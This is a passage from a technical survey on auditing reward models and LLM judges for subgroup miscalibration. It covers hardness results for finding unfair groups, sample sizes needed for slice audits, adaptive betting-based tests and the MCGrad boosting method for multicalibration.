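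Even then, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee anything useful for general halfspaces, assuming that learning with errors, a problem on which cryptographers have built encryption schemes, is hard. The proof uses a classifier that divides the feature space into thin parallel stripes perpendicular to a secret direction. It accepts everyone in every other stripe and rejects everyone else, apart from a little noise at the edges. An auditor who sees only features and decisions must distinguish this classifier from one that flips a fair coin for each person, which no fast algorithm can do under the assumption.

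Unlike the coin-flipping classifier, the striped classifier does not treat every halfspace alike. A narrow band inside an accepting stripe defines two halfspaces, one made up of the band and everything to its left, the other of the band and everything to its right. Together they count the people in the band twice and everyone else once. The classifier accepts half of the whole population but almost everyone in the band, so the violations in the two halfspaces add up to the excess in the band. At least one of the halfspaces therefore has at least half of that excess. An auditor that could reliably find such a halfspace would therefore solve learning with errors.

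Even reporting whether an unfair halfspace exists, without naming it, is computationally hard. Accepting a group with a smaller violation doesn't help much either. If d is the number of features, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee to find a group with even 1/d of the largest violation, or 1/d², or any other fixed power of 1/d.

This lower bound depends on the assumption that no algorithm can solve learning with errors, even in nearly exponential time. If someone found a fast algorithm for that problem, the proof would no longer rule out a fast auditor, but the algorithm would not by itself provide one.

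Hsu and colleagues found an algorithm for the special case of homogeneous halfspaces, whose boundaries pass through the centre of the data, so that each contains exactly half the population. The algorithm finds a homogeneous halfspace whose gap in acceptance rate is within 2ε of the largest. For any fixed ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows quickly as ε shrinks. Even if the exponent were only 1/ε, an audit at ε = 0.1 with an embedding of 1,000 numbers would need around 10^30 examples.

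The tractable case also doesn't cover small slices such as the earlier one in which one response admits ignorance. That slice made up 4% of the data, and no group of that size is a homogeneous halfspace. Hsu and colleagues show how to extend the search to other sizes if a suitable learner exists. Among groups of equal size, the violation is a linear function of the rule's accuracy, so an auditor can search one size at a time. Searching sizes from 10% to 50% of the data in 80 steps would add at most 0.01 to the error. But Hsu and colleagues knew of no efficient learner for general halfspaces with a small enough error, even on Gaussian data.

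### Forecasting the model's own errors

In practice, an auditor can search for bad groups by fitting a standard regression to predict the size of the model's error on each input. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this succeeds.

The error here is the squared loss, (y − p)². A model that outputs p already implies an estimate of this loss. If the first response really wins with probability p, the average loss is

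p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, for example, the model's own estimate is 0.09. To see when a forecaster can beat this estimate, expand the loss. Since y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and so

(y − p)² = y − 2py + p² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The actual loss therefore differs from the model's own estimate by (1 − 2p)(y − p), which is the residual times a factor that depends only on p. A forecaster can improve on the estimate only by predicting something about the residuals, which is what an auditor does.

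**From a forecast to a violation.** Write z for (1 − 2p)(y − p) and δ(x) for the difference between the forecast and the model's own estimate. Define the forecaster's advantage as the amount by which it lowers the mean squared error in predicting the loss:

advantage = E[z²] − E[(z − δ)²] = 2E[δz] − E[δ²]

E[δ²] cannot be negative, so an advantage of A requires E[δz] to be at least A/2. Written in full, this condition is

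E[δ(x) · (1 − 2p) · (y − p)] ≥ A/2

The left side has the same form as a multicalibration violation, except that δ(x)(1 − 2p) gives each comparison a weight between −1 and 1, instead of the 0 or 1 that a group gives it.

Suppose an auditor has found a violation, meaning weights δ between −1 and 1 for which E[δz] = b, with b positive. Adding bδ to the model's own estimate gives a forecast with an advantage of 2b² − b²E[δ²], which is at least b² because E[δ²] is at most 1. Neither an advantage nor a violation can exist without the other, though their sizes can differ because one bound involves a square.

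Suppose medical questions make up 10% of comparisons. The model gives the first response a 0.9 probability of winning in each of them, but the first response wins only 60% of the time. The model estimates its loss at 0.09, while its actual average loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. A forecaster that learns to predict 0.33 for medical questions gains an advantage of 0.24² = 0.058 on them, or 0.0058 over the whole data set. Looking for comparisons where the forecast exceeds the model's own estimate will then turn up the medical questions.

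This method also suits reward models because its loss does not depend on which response comes first. Swapping the two responses changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, so both factors in (1 − 2p)(y − p) change sign and their product stays the same. A forecaster therefore finds groups on which the reward model is too confident, or not confident enough, in the response it scores higher.

The errors a forecaster can find depend on its inputs. If it is given only p, any advantage reveals an ordinary calibration error. If it is also given the features of the input, an advantage reveals a multicalibration violation. Gollakota and colleagues also consider forecasters that use a representation from inside the model or from elsewhere. Outside information can expose errors that no search over the model's own inputs would find. In their example, a hospital uses a model trained only on X-rays but also has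 its patients' medical histories.

### The blind spot near 50%

When p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the squared loss is 0.25 whichever response wins, so the model's estimate of its own loss is always correct. A model that outputs 0.5 for every comparison in a group would therefore pass this test even if the first response won all of them.

Comparisons near 50% are almost as hard to audit. The table covers the case where the first response wins 30 percentage points less often than the model predicts.

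| Predicted preference | Actual win rate | Model's own estimate of its loss | Actual average loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 40% | 0.210 | 0.330 | 0.120 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 0.55 | 25% | 0.2475 | 0.2775 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

The same bias changes the loss eight times as much when the predicted preference is 0.9 as when it is 0.55. The loss forecaster's largest possible advantage is the square of this change in loss, so it is 64 times as large at 0.9. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, every comparison with a score gap below 0.2 has a predicted preference between 0.45 and 0.55. If many comparisons fall in that range, a loss forecaster that finds no advantage gives little information about whether the model is biased on them.

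The logistic loss used to train reward models has the same blind spot, because it is equal for both outcomes at p = 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.4 to the squared loss whenever the first response wins moves the blind spot to p = 0.7. A 30-point bias at p = 0.5 then changes the loss by 0.12. The order of the responses now matters, so the auditor must fix it by a rule that ignores the label, such as putting the longer response first. Fitting a regression directly to the residuals also avoids the factor 1 − 2p, but it needs a fixed order for the same reason.

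Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public data sets, on credit defaults and bank marketing. They trained six types of model, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and four types of loss forecaster. They measured each model's calibration error on 13 subgroups in one data set and 15 in the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

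Across models and forecasters, the forecaster's advantage tended to be larger when the model's worst subgroup error was larger. When the forecaster was a neural network, its advantage for decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes was also larger on the subgroups where those models were worse calibrated. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the forecaster had almost no advantage on any subgroup. These results support regression as a practical search method, at least for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns. Preference data is harder to search because an auditor must first turn long texts into features.

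### Correcting can be easier than certifying

Now suppose the search for the best group is easy because the auditor has an oracle, a procedure that takes a list of weighted comparisons and returns the group in the class that best fits the weights. Okoroafor shows that, even with such an oracle, it can be hard to compute how far a given model is from being multicalibrated.

The number of oracle calls depends on how the auditor adds up the violations. The swap error allows a different group at each value the model predicts, so the auditor makes two calls per value, one to find the group with the largest positive violation and one to find the group with the largest negative violation. The auditor keeps the violation with the larger magnitude at each value and sums these magnitudes. This takes 2m calls for a model that predicts m different values, or 20 calls for ten values.

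The ordinary error uses the same group at every value and adds up the absolute violations. If the auditor knew whether the model was too high or too low on that group at each value, one oracle call would be enough, because the auditor could flip the weights wherever the model was too high. But the auditor doesn't know this, and with m values there are 2^m possible patterns of too high and too low. Trying them all takes 1,024 calls for ten values and about 10^30 for a hundred.

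Okoroafor proves that no shortcut works in general by encoding MAX-CUT, the known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. In the proof, each point becomes a predicted value and each link becomes three inputs. Choosing "too high" or "too low" for a value puts its point on one side or the other, and the best group then picks out the links that run between the sides. An algorithm that measured the ordinary error accurately would solve MAX-CUT almost perfectly, and doing that is NP-hard.

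The result holds even for classes in which the oracle runs in linear time. It rules out fast algorithms that come within a small constant factor of the true error, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Okoroafor's October 2026 paper still states this as an assumption.

This is consistent with the equivalence that Kearns and colleagues proved, because their measure has no bands. Each group has a single violation with a single sign, so the auditor never has to guess a pattern of signs. The auditor also has no pattern to guess under multiaccuracy, or under the earlier definition of multicalibration, which sets a separate tolerance for each group and band. The extra hardness appears only when the auditor adds up one group's absolute violations over many values.

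Roughly estimating the ordinary error takes much less computation. Okoroafor gives a fixed list of fewer than 4m patterns, chosen so that at least one of them captures 1/√m of any group's total error. With a hundred values (m = 100), this takes fewer than 400 calls, but an estimate of 0.02 could mean the true error is anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, even before allowing for sampling noise.

The same list is good enough for learning. Okoroafor's algorithm makes the error on every pattern so small that the total stays within the tolerance even after multiplying by √m. It can do this because it produces the predictions itself, while someone measuring an existing model must accept that model's predictions. The number of oracle calls is polynomial but large. It grows with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε multiplies the number of calls by about 64.

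A developer with a good oracle may therefore be able to build a multicalibrated predictor of preferences in reasonable time, but an outside evaluator with the same oracle can't compute the error of someone else's model. The older correction algorithm, which can start from an existing reward model, also needs only polynomially many oracle calls.

The evaluator has some ways around the problem. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so the evaluator can certify a model with a low swap error using only 2m calls. A high swap error is less conclusive, because it can be up to m times the ordinary error. The evaluator can also ask the developer to round all predictions to ten values, which makes the full search of 1,024 patterns practical. The result applies only to the rounded model, and rounding can add errors.

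### Errors that no finite sample can measure

Some measures of miscalibration are impossible to estimate even with unlimited computing time. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (2026), Derhake, Devic and colleagues study a natural measure, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make a model perfectly multicalibrated. They prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate this distance in general.

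Suppose there are three equally common kinds of comparison, each with the longer response listed first, and the model predicts 0.5 for all of them.

| Comparisons | True win rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 80% | 0.5 |
| Long and medical | 20% | 0.5 |
| Medical only | 80% | 0.5 |

The win rate averages 50% over the long group and 50% over the medical group, so the model is perfectly calibrated on both and its distance is zero. If the win rate for "long only" rises from 80% to 80.0001%, the prediction of 0.5 is no longer exactly right for the long group. The only predictor that is perfectly calibrated on both groups is now the one that gives each kind of comparison its true rate, which requires changing every prediction by 0.3. The distance therefore jumps from zero to 0.3, even though the change in win rate could be made too small for any given sample to detect.

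The ordinary violation defined earlier changes much less in the same example, rising from zero to less than one millionth. An auditor can estimate this kind of violation from data.

Derhake and colleagues also examine a simpler measure. For each group, it takes the smallest change that would make the model calibrated on that group alone and weights that change by the group's share of the data. The model's score is the largest of these weighted changes. This measure has a different flaw, which is that a model can have a low score that only a large change would lower further. A developer who corrects the model in small steps can therefore get stuck.

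They propose two replacements and prove them equivalent. One smooths the distance so that tiny changes in the true rates no longer make it jump. The other measures the distance to calibration on the groups and their overlaps. In the example, the second would require a prediction of 0.2 for comparisons that are both long and medical, so the model would be 0.3 away from its target before and after the tiny change.

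Auditing calibration can be hard even without groups. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that no finite sample suffices to audit the exact expected calibration error, because that error allows a separate test at every possible prediction. A reward model rarely outputs exactly the same probability twice, so an evaluator can't measure a win rate at each one. Evaluators can solve this by using fixed bands of predictions, or tests that change only gradually as the prediction changes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* shows that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance to calibration can also grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. This affects judges that pick the best of many responses, but not those that compare two.

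### What real data looks like

The hardness proofs rely on data built to defeat the auditor, such as thin stripes along a secret direction. Ordinary failures of reward models probably look different. For example, a reward model might prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance. One or two conditions describe this failure, so an exhaustive search over short rules would find it if the developer had tagged the right features. Otherwise, the failure appears only as a region of the embedding space, and the auditor has to rely on heuristics that may miss it.

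Evidence from a broad range of trained models is fairly reassuring. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* compares models on tabular, image and language data, from simple decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters. Models that were well calibrated overall without any correction tended to be relatively well calibrated on subgroups too. Correcting calibration on subgroups mainly helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, and standard calibration methods sometimes improved subgroup calibration as well.

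That study covers protected groups, such as those defined by ethnicity, race or income. It shows that errors on these groups are often small, but it doesn't test whether an auditor could find a bad group that nobody had named. Its models are also small by current standards, and they predict labels rather than preferences between two long responses.

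## How many labelled comparisons an audit needs

Even an auditor with unlimited computing time needs enough labels to tell a real failure from chance. Testing one suspected group takes a few hundred labels from that group. Searching many groups takes more, and correcting a model's predictions on all of them can take far more than that.

### One group, named beforehand

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model misjudges hedged medical answers, which appear in 1% of comparisons. The auditor collects comparisons that contain such answers, orders the responses in each by a rule that ignores the label, and averages the residuals. Chance alone will move the average away from zero, so the auditor must decide how far from zero it has to be to count as evidence.

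Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, start from two probabilities. The Type I error rate is the chance of declaring a sound model faulty, usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a fault that exists, usually set at 80%. Their formula compares two groups. For one group, compared with the model's own predictions, it becomes

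n = (z₁ + z₂)² × variance / gap²

Here z₁ = 1.96 for a 5% Type I error rate and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. The variance of a residual is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are equally likely to win. For a 10-point gap,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The auditor needs about 200 comparisons from the slice, which requires a random sample of about 20,000. Membership in the slice doesn't depend on the label, so an auditor who collects new data can filter 20,000 unlabelled comparisons first and pay raters to label only the 200 or so in the slice. An auditor working with an existing benchmark doesn't have this option.

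The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the auditor wants to show. Showing that the model is less accurate on the slice than on another group takes about 390 comparisons from each group, because the auditor must estimate two averages. If the auditor will tolerate a 5-point gap and wants to show that a true gap of 10 points exceeds it, only the remaining 5 points count. Halving the gap in the formula quadruples the requirement, from about 195 comparisons to about 780.

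### One group among a thousand

Now suppose the auditor tests 1,000 groups. If the model is sound on all of them, a 5% error rate still produces about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each group. The first constant rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and

n = (4.06 + 0.84)² × 25 = 600

A random sample must now contain about 60,000 comparisons. If each group holds 1% of the data, the same sample includes about 600 comparisons from each group, because the groups overlap.

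The number of labelled comparisons needed in each group grows slowly with the number of candidate groups. Choosing three of twenty yes-or-no features, and a value for each, defines 9,120 groups, and each would need about 725 labelled comparisons. With a million groups, each would need about 990. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data instead of 1%, the audit needs ten times as many labelled comparisons in total.

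Most public test sets are too small for such an audit. For five of them, the table shows the smallest gap an auditor could detect with 80% power in a slice that contains 1% of the test set and where the model always predicts 0.5. The test set sizes come from *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*.

| Test set | Comparisons | In a 1% slice | Detectable gap, one named slice | Detectable gap, 1,000 candidates |
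|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 709 | 7 | 47 points | none |
| RewardBench | about 3,000 | 30 | 25 points | 42 points |
| PPE | 10,200 | 102 | 14 points | 24 points |
| Arena conversations | 53,800 | 538 | 6 points | 11 points |
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 739 | 5 points | 9 points |

A 1% slice of MT-Bench's 709 comparisons contains about seven. Even a unanimous result in seven comparisons would occur by chance 1.6% of the time, so no result could pass the corrected test. The problem is worse in practice because the 709 comparisons cover only 80 questions. All seven comparisons in a slice could involve answers to the same question, in which case they would not be independent evidence.

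Medical audits have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, includes a simulation in which 8,000 patients per group gave 73% power to detect a 5-point disparity and 12,000 gave 88%. None of the benchmark's 78 subgroups had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups share many members, because their chance errors tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the largest chance error directly. They resample the audit data with replacement, measure how far each group's average moves, and record the largest movement after scaling for group size. Repeating this many times gives margins of error that, in large samples, hold for all groups at once with 95% probability. The auditor can therefore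 look at the results before deciding which group to report. The method can cover infinite collections of groups, but the margins widen sharply for very small groups.

Cherian and Candès also offer a looser standard for auditors who want a list of groups to investigate. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that should not have been flagged. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. They tested 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, limiting the false discovery rate to 10%. This standard suits a reward model audit in which people will examine every flagged group anyway.

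### Learning predictions that are calibrated on every group

A developer who wants to correct the model needs enough data both to show that its predictions are wrong and to set them properly. Let ε be the largest multicalibration error the developer will accept, with each group's absolute violations summed over all predicted values. At ε = 0.05, predictions for a group that contains all the data can be off by 5 percentage points on average.

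*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient for a multicalibration error of at most ε, provided the number of groups grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 comparisons at ε = 0.1, 8,000 at 0.05 and a million at 0.01. Calibration without groups takes only about 1/ε², because a model can satisfy it by predicting the overall win rate every time.

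The proof that 1/ε³ samples are necessary uses about 1/ε kinds of input whose win rates rise in small steps, and a small set of groups that, in combination, can approximate any cut-off along those steps. A model that is multicalibrated on these groups must predict the win rate at each step to within roughly ε. Estimating one win rate that precisely takes about 1/ε² samples, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³. The result holds only if the number of groups grows, at least slowly, as ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups k, predicting the average win rate for each combination of group memberships takes only about 2^k/ε² samples.

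The number of groups adds surprisingly little. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an algorithm that needs about

(1/ε + log|G|) / ε²

samples, where |G| is the number of groups. At ε = 0.05, the first term in the brackets is 20 and a million groups add 14, so the total rises from about 8,000 to 13,600. Earlier algorithms that reached the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised predictors, which can give the same comparison a different prediction each time. Noarov and Roth's predictor always gives the same one.

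Their algorithm must enumerate the groups, which isn't feasible for a class such as all linear classifiers on an embedding. For large or infinite classes, the VC dimension, d, replaces the logarithm of the number of groups. d is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide in every possible way. Rules of the form "longer than t words" have d = 1, because they can select the longer of two responses alone but never the shorter one alone. Linear classifiers on an embedding of 1,000 numbers have d = 1,001.

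Okoroafor gives an algorithm that searches the class only through an oracle and needs about d/ε³ samples. Enumerating the class would need about 1/ε³ + d/ε². For the linear classifiers at ε = 0.05, that is 8 million samples with the oracle and about 408,000 with enumeration. Okoroafor proves that a learner limited to a polynomial number of oracle calls can't avoid the extra factor of 1/ε when d is between about 1/ε and some fixed power of 1/ε. The developer can therefore make the search feasible by collecting more labels.

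Measuring the error of someone else's model takes fewer labels than learning with an oracle. If the model predicts m different values, Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² samples are enough to estimate its error to within ε, though computing the estimate can be intractable. With ten predicted values and the same linear classifiers, that is about 404,000 comparisons. For small ε, the proven lower bound grows only as √d/ε², so estimators that need fewer samples may exist.

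Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker guarantee than multicalibration and needs fewer labels. It combines multiaccuracy on the groups with calibration over the whole data set. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that it takes about log|G|/ε² + 1/ε^2.5 samples if the predictor may be randomized. At ε = 0.01, the second term is 100,000, compared with a million for multicalibration. A deterministic predictor needs more samples because the second term becomes (log|G|)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3).

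These rates give only a weak guarantee for a rare group. Because the error weights a group's bias by its share of the data, ruling out a 10-point bias in a 1% slice requires ε below 0.001, which makes 1/ε³ more than a billion. If the auditor names the slice beforehand, testing it takes 20,000 comparisons. Halving the slice's share doubles the number needed for the test but multiplies 1/ε³ by eight. The 1/ε³ rate describes the worst case, and a real data set may need far fewer comparisons, but a developer can't rely on a general guarantee to find narrow failures. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* acknowledges that its own method's guarantees weaken for rare groups, whose errors are also harder to estimate.

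### Testing a group that a search found

An auditor who searches for the worst group and then tests it on the same data will overstate the problem. Suppose a model has no real weakness in any of 1,000 groups with 200 members each. Chance alone moves each group's average residual by about 3.5 points, and if these errors are independent, the worst group will typically show a gap of about 12 points.

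The simplest remedy is to split the data, search one part and test the result on the other. Because only one group is tested, 200 fresh members are enough to confirm a 10-point gap. However, the search may pick the wrong group. If one of the 1,000 groups has a real 10-point gap and the search part contains 200 of its members, that group will rank worst only about one time in four, because another group will usually show a larger gap by chance. Testing the 20 worst groups raises the chance of including the real one to about 70%, but correcting for 20 tests raises the number of fresh members needed to about 370 per group.

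Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, developed a test that doesn't need to settle on one group. It asks whether any set of inputs exists on which the model's predictions are off by more than a tolerance δ, such as 5 points. To test whether the predictions are too low, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Split the audit data into a training part and a test part.
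2. On the training part, fit several models that predict the residual from the input and the original prediction. Feng and colleagues used random forests and kernel logistic regression with various settings.
3. For each residual model, sort the test part from the highest predicted residual to the lowest.
4. Go down the list and keep a running total of (y − p − δ) multiplied by the predicted residual, stopping before the predicted residuals turn negative. Record the highest point that any of the totals reaches.
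5. Simulate new labels as if the true probability were p + δ for every comparison, and find the highest point again. Repeat this many times. Reject the model if the real peak is higher than 95% of the simulated ones.

If a residual model has found a real failure, its running total climbs through the affected comparisons and then levels off or falls. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and a residual model predicts +0.2 for 100 comparisons and +0.02 for another 900. The actual residuals average +0.2 for the first 100 and zero for the other 900. Each of the first 100 adds (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.2 = 0.03 on average, so the total reaches 3.0. Each of the other 900 then adds (0 − 0.05) × 0.02 = −0.001 on average, which brings the total down to 2.1. A test that used only the final total would lose part of the signal. The position of the peak also shows roughly how many comparisons the failure affects.

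With a single split, the test keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any sample size, even if the residual models are poor. Feng and colleagues also give a cross-validated version, which uses every comparison for both training and testing. It usually has more power, but its guarantee holds only in large samples and requires the residual models to stabilize as the data grows. Trying more residual models weakens the power bound only slightly, because the bound depends only logarithmically on their number.

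In simulations with ten input variables, the test had more power than five alternatives in every setting. Random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because that forest had already learned most of the patterns random forests can detect. Kernel logistic regression found more of the errors. An auditor should therefore include residual models of a different type from the reward model.

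Feng and colleagues then audited two models on real data with a tolerance of 5 points. They audited a random forest that predicted hospital readmissions on 2,000 to 8,000 patients. The test detected that the forest overestimated risk, and an early peak in the running total suggested that the problem affected a small group. They also audited a neural network that classified online comments as toxic, using 2,000 to 6,000 comments. The network underestimated toxicity, and the running total climbed steadily, which suggested a widespread problem. After the network's own prediction, the most useful variable for finding the errors was whether a comment related to Black identities. This second audit is closer to an audit of preference data because the residual models used text embeddings as well as labelled identities.

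A rejection means that the reward model has not properly used information in the inputs about people's choices, but its errors don't always form a coherent slice. The test requires every prediction to be close to the true probability for that input, so a model that predicts 0.5 for everything fails if the residual models can predict which response will win.

### Choosing the next comparison after seeing the last

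When labels are expensive, auditors often look at a few results, form a suspicion and choose the next cases based on it. This violates the assumptions of an ordinary significance test. An auditor who checks the evidence after every label and stops at the first significant result will eventually reject even a sound model.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The hypothesis under test is that the model's accuracy is at least q on every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of the data. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeats four steps:

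1. Choose a group, using any of the earlier results.
2. Draw a random comparison from that group and obtain its label.
3. Multiply the money by the probability of the result if the group's accuracy were some lower value, divided by its probability if the accuracy were q.
4. Declare a failure if the money reaches 20. Otherwise continue or stop, as desired.

If q = 0.85 and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 0.60, a mistake multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the true accuracy is exactly 0.85, the average multiplier is 0.85 × 0.71 + 0.15 × 2.67 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, whichever groups the auditor chooses and whenever they stop.

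The number of labels needed depends heavily on the size of the failure. If the group's accuracy is 0.60, the money reaches 20 after about 16 labels. If the accuracy is 0.75 and the auditor bets on that value, it takes about 90. Both figures assume that the auditor bets on the right group from the start. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the failing accuracy from earlier results. They also spread the initial money over many possible starting points, so that losses during an early learning period matter less.

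A second series of bets tests whether the model can pass the audit. The auditor hypothesizes that the search will have settled on a failing group by label m, such as the fortieth. From then on, the auditor uses the second series to bet that the chosen groups have an accuracy above q. If the money in this series reaches 20, the model passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can have useful power before label m. The hypotheses behind the two series can't both be true, so running both tests doesn't raise the 5% error rate.

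The first test of the method used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated scores and planted failures of different sizes in chemistry. The automated auditor trained small neural networks on text embeddings to predict where the model would fail, and could request up to 250 labels. Among the adaptive tests, the version with both refinements found failures most often. An auditor that knew where the failure was could finish with 15 to 25 labels. No method reported a failure in the runs without a planted one.

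The second experiment used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The data were 2,268 comparisons with human annotations in 28 categories. Overall agreement was 88%, but it ranged from 58% to 100% by category and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. The auditor received only embeddings of the notes and the instructions for each category, not the category labels themselves. It still learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. The version with both refinements again needed the fewest labels among auditors that weren't given the weak categories in advance.

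These failures were much easier to find than a 10-point error in 1% of comparisons. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and the largest planted failure lowered accuracy on chemistry to between 25% and 40%. The guarantee also requires the auditor to draw comparisons at random from each chosen group. If the auditor writes new test cases instead, any failure found applies to cases like those and may be rarer in ordinary use.

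### When the search finds nothing

A null result on a named group still limits how large the error can be. If 200 comparisons have an average residual of zero, the 95% confidence interval includes biases of up to about 7 points in either direction. With 30 comparisons, the number in a 1% slice of RewardBench, it would include biases of up to 18 points. Reporting these intervals is more informative than reporting only that the difference was not significant.

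A null result also depends on how the auditor searches. The test by Feng and colleagues can miss a large error if none of the residual models can predict it, and a group can go undetected because of computational limits even when labels are plentiful. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had planted failures. Those passes were statistically valid because the hypothesis concerned only what that auditor would find. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies the absence of failing groups only as m grows without limit, and only for an auditor certain to find a failing group eventually if one exists.

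An auditor can measure how often a search finds failures by planting some in the preference data. For example, the auditor could change labels in a known 1% slice until the model has a 10-point bias there, run the whole search, and repeat with other slices. If the search finds 30% of the planted failures, a null result on the original data is weak evidence that there are no similar failures. A higher detection rate makes a null result stronger evidence, but only about failures that resemble the planted ones.

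## Multicalibrating a judge without naming the groups

The original correction algorithm requires a class of groups and an auditor that can search it, but many developers can't say which groups they want to protect. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers at Meta struggled with this, and describe a method, MCGrad, that requires only a table of features. In October 2026, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applied MCGrad to LLM judges. Its method, CaLLM, takes its features from text embeddings, so it can correct errors on groups that nobody has named or tagged.

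### Boosted trees in place of a list of groups

A decision tree sorts comparisons by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the first response exceeds 400 words, until each comparison reaches a leaf. The tree adjusts the predictions for all comparisons in a leaf by the same amount. Gradient boosting fits a tree to the residuals, applies a small fraction of its adjustments, recomputes the residuals and fits the next tree.

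Each leaf is a group, so fitting trees amounts to searching for groups with bad residuals. MCGrad adjusts the log-odds of the prediction, which for a Bradley-Terry reward model is the score difference r1 − r2. Suppose g(x) equals 1 in one leaf and 0 elsewhere. Raising the log-odds by a small amount c throughout the leaf changes the average logistic loss by about

−c · E[g(x) · (y − p(x))]

If the leaf's residuals average above or below zero, shifting its predictions slightly in that direction lowers the loss. No small shift helps when the average is exactly zero. Boosting that fully minimises the loss therefore gives multiaccuracy on every group that a tree of the permitted size can isolate, even though nobody has specified those groups.

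To get multicalibration, MCGrad adds the current prediction to the features. A leaf can then hold, for example, long medical comparisons with a prediction between 0.6 and 0.8. The full procedure is:

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. On the rest, fit a set of boosted trees to the features and the current prediction.
3. Multiply all the new log-odds by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss.
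4. Treat the new predictions as the current ones and return to step 2. Stop when a round fails to lower the loss on the validation data, and discard that round.
5. Refit the chosen number of rounds on all the labelled data.

One round is rarely enough, because the corrected predictions fall into new bands. A new band can mix comparisons from many leaves of many trees, so its predictions may still be miscalibrated after the first round. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of their 11 data sets. Four data sets needed 20 rounds or more.

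Step 3 saves time by scaling up all the log-odds with a single multiplication. Boosting applies only about 3% of each tree's adjustment, to avoid fitting noise, which tends to leave the log-odds slightly too small. Stretching every prediction by a few per cent would take many trees, because a tree can only add a constant within each leaf.

Because of step 4, MCGrad returns the original predictions unchanged if even the first round raises the validation loss. By default, MCGrad also requires each leaf to have at least 160 training examples, and the sum of p(1 − p) over them must reach 20. Where predictions are near 0.99, the second requirement takes about 2,000 examples. Without it, a tree could isolate a few confident predictions that all happened to be right and push them to near certainty. But these limits also restrict what MCGrad can find. With the default settings, a slice that makes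 up 1% of the data can get its own leaf only if the training set has at least 16,000 comparisons.

Tax and colleagues prove that the remaining multicalibration error is small if another round would barely change the predictions and the trees in that round come close to the best possible combination of trees. The second condition plays the same role as κ, the auditor's strength in Ye and Li's bound, and is just as hard to check. Early stopping can end the procedure before the first condition holds, so the theorem may not cover the model a developer ends up using.

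### Results on tables and at Meta

The 11 public data sets covered census records, credit, mortgages, marketing and medical visits, and the starting model on each was a logistic regression. To measure multicalibration error, Tax and colleagues sorted each group's members by prediction and found the stretch of the list whose residuals had the largest total, positive or negative. They divided this total by the typical size of the sampling noise and reported the value for the worst group. This measure doesn't require choosing prediction bands in advance.

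On a large collection of automatically generated groups, MCGrad lowered the error by 56% on average and beat every alternative on 10 of the 11 data sets. The original correction algorithm, which worked from a short list of groups, lowered it by 1.4%. On the listed groups, MCGrad lowered the error by 54% on average without having the list, compared with 36% for the original algorithm. Another tree-based method that was given the list lowered it by 51%.

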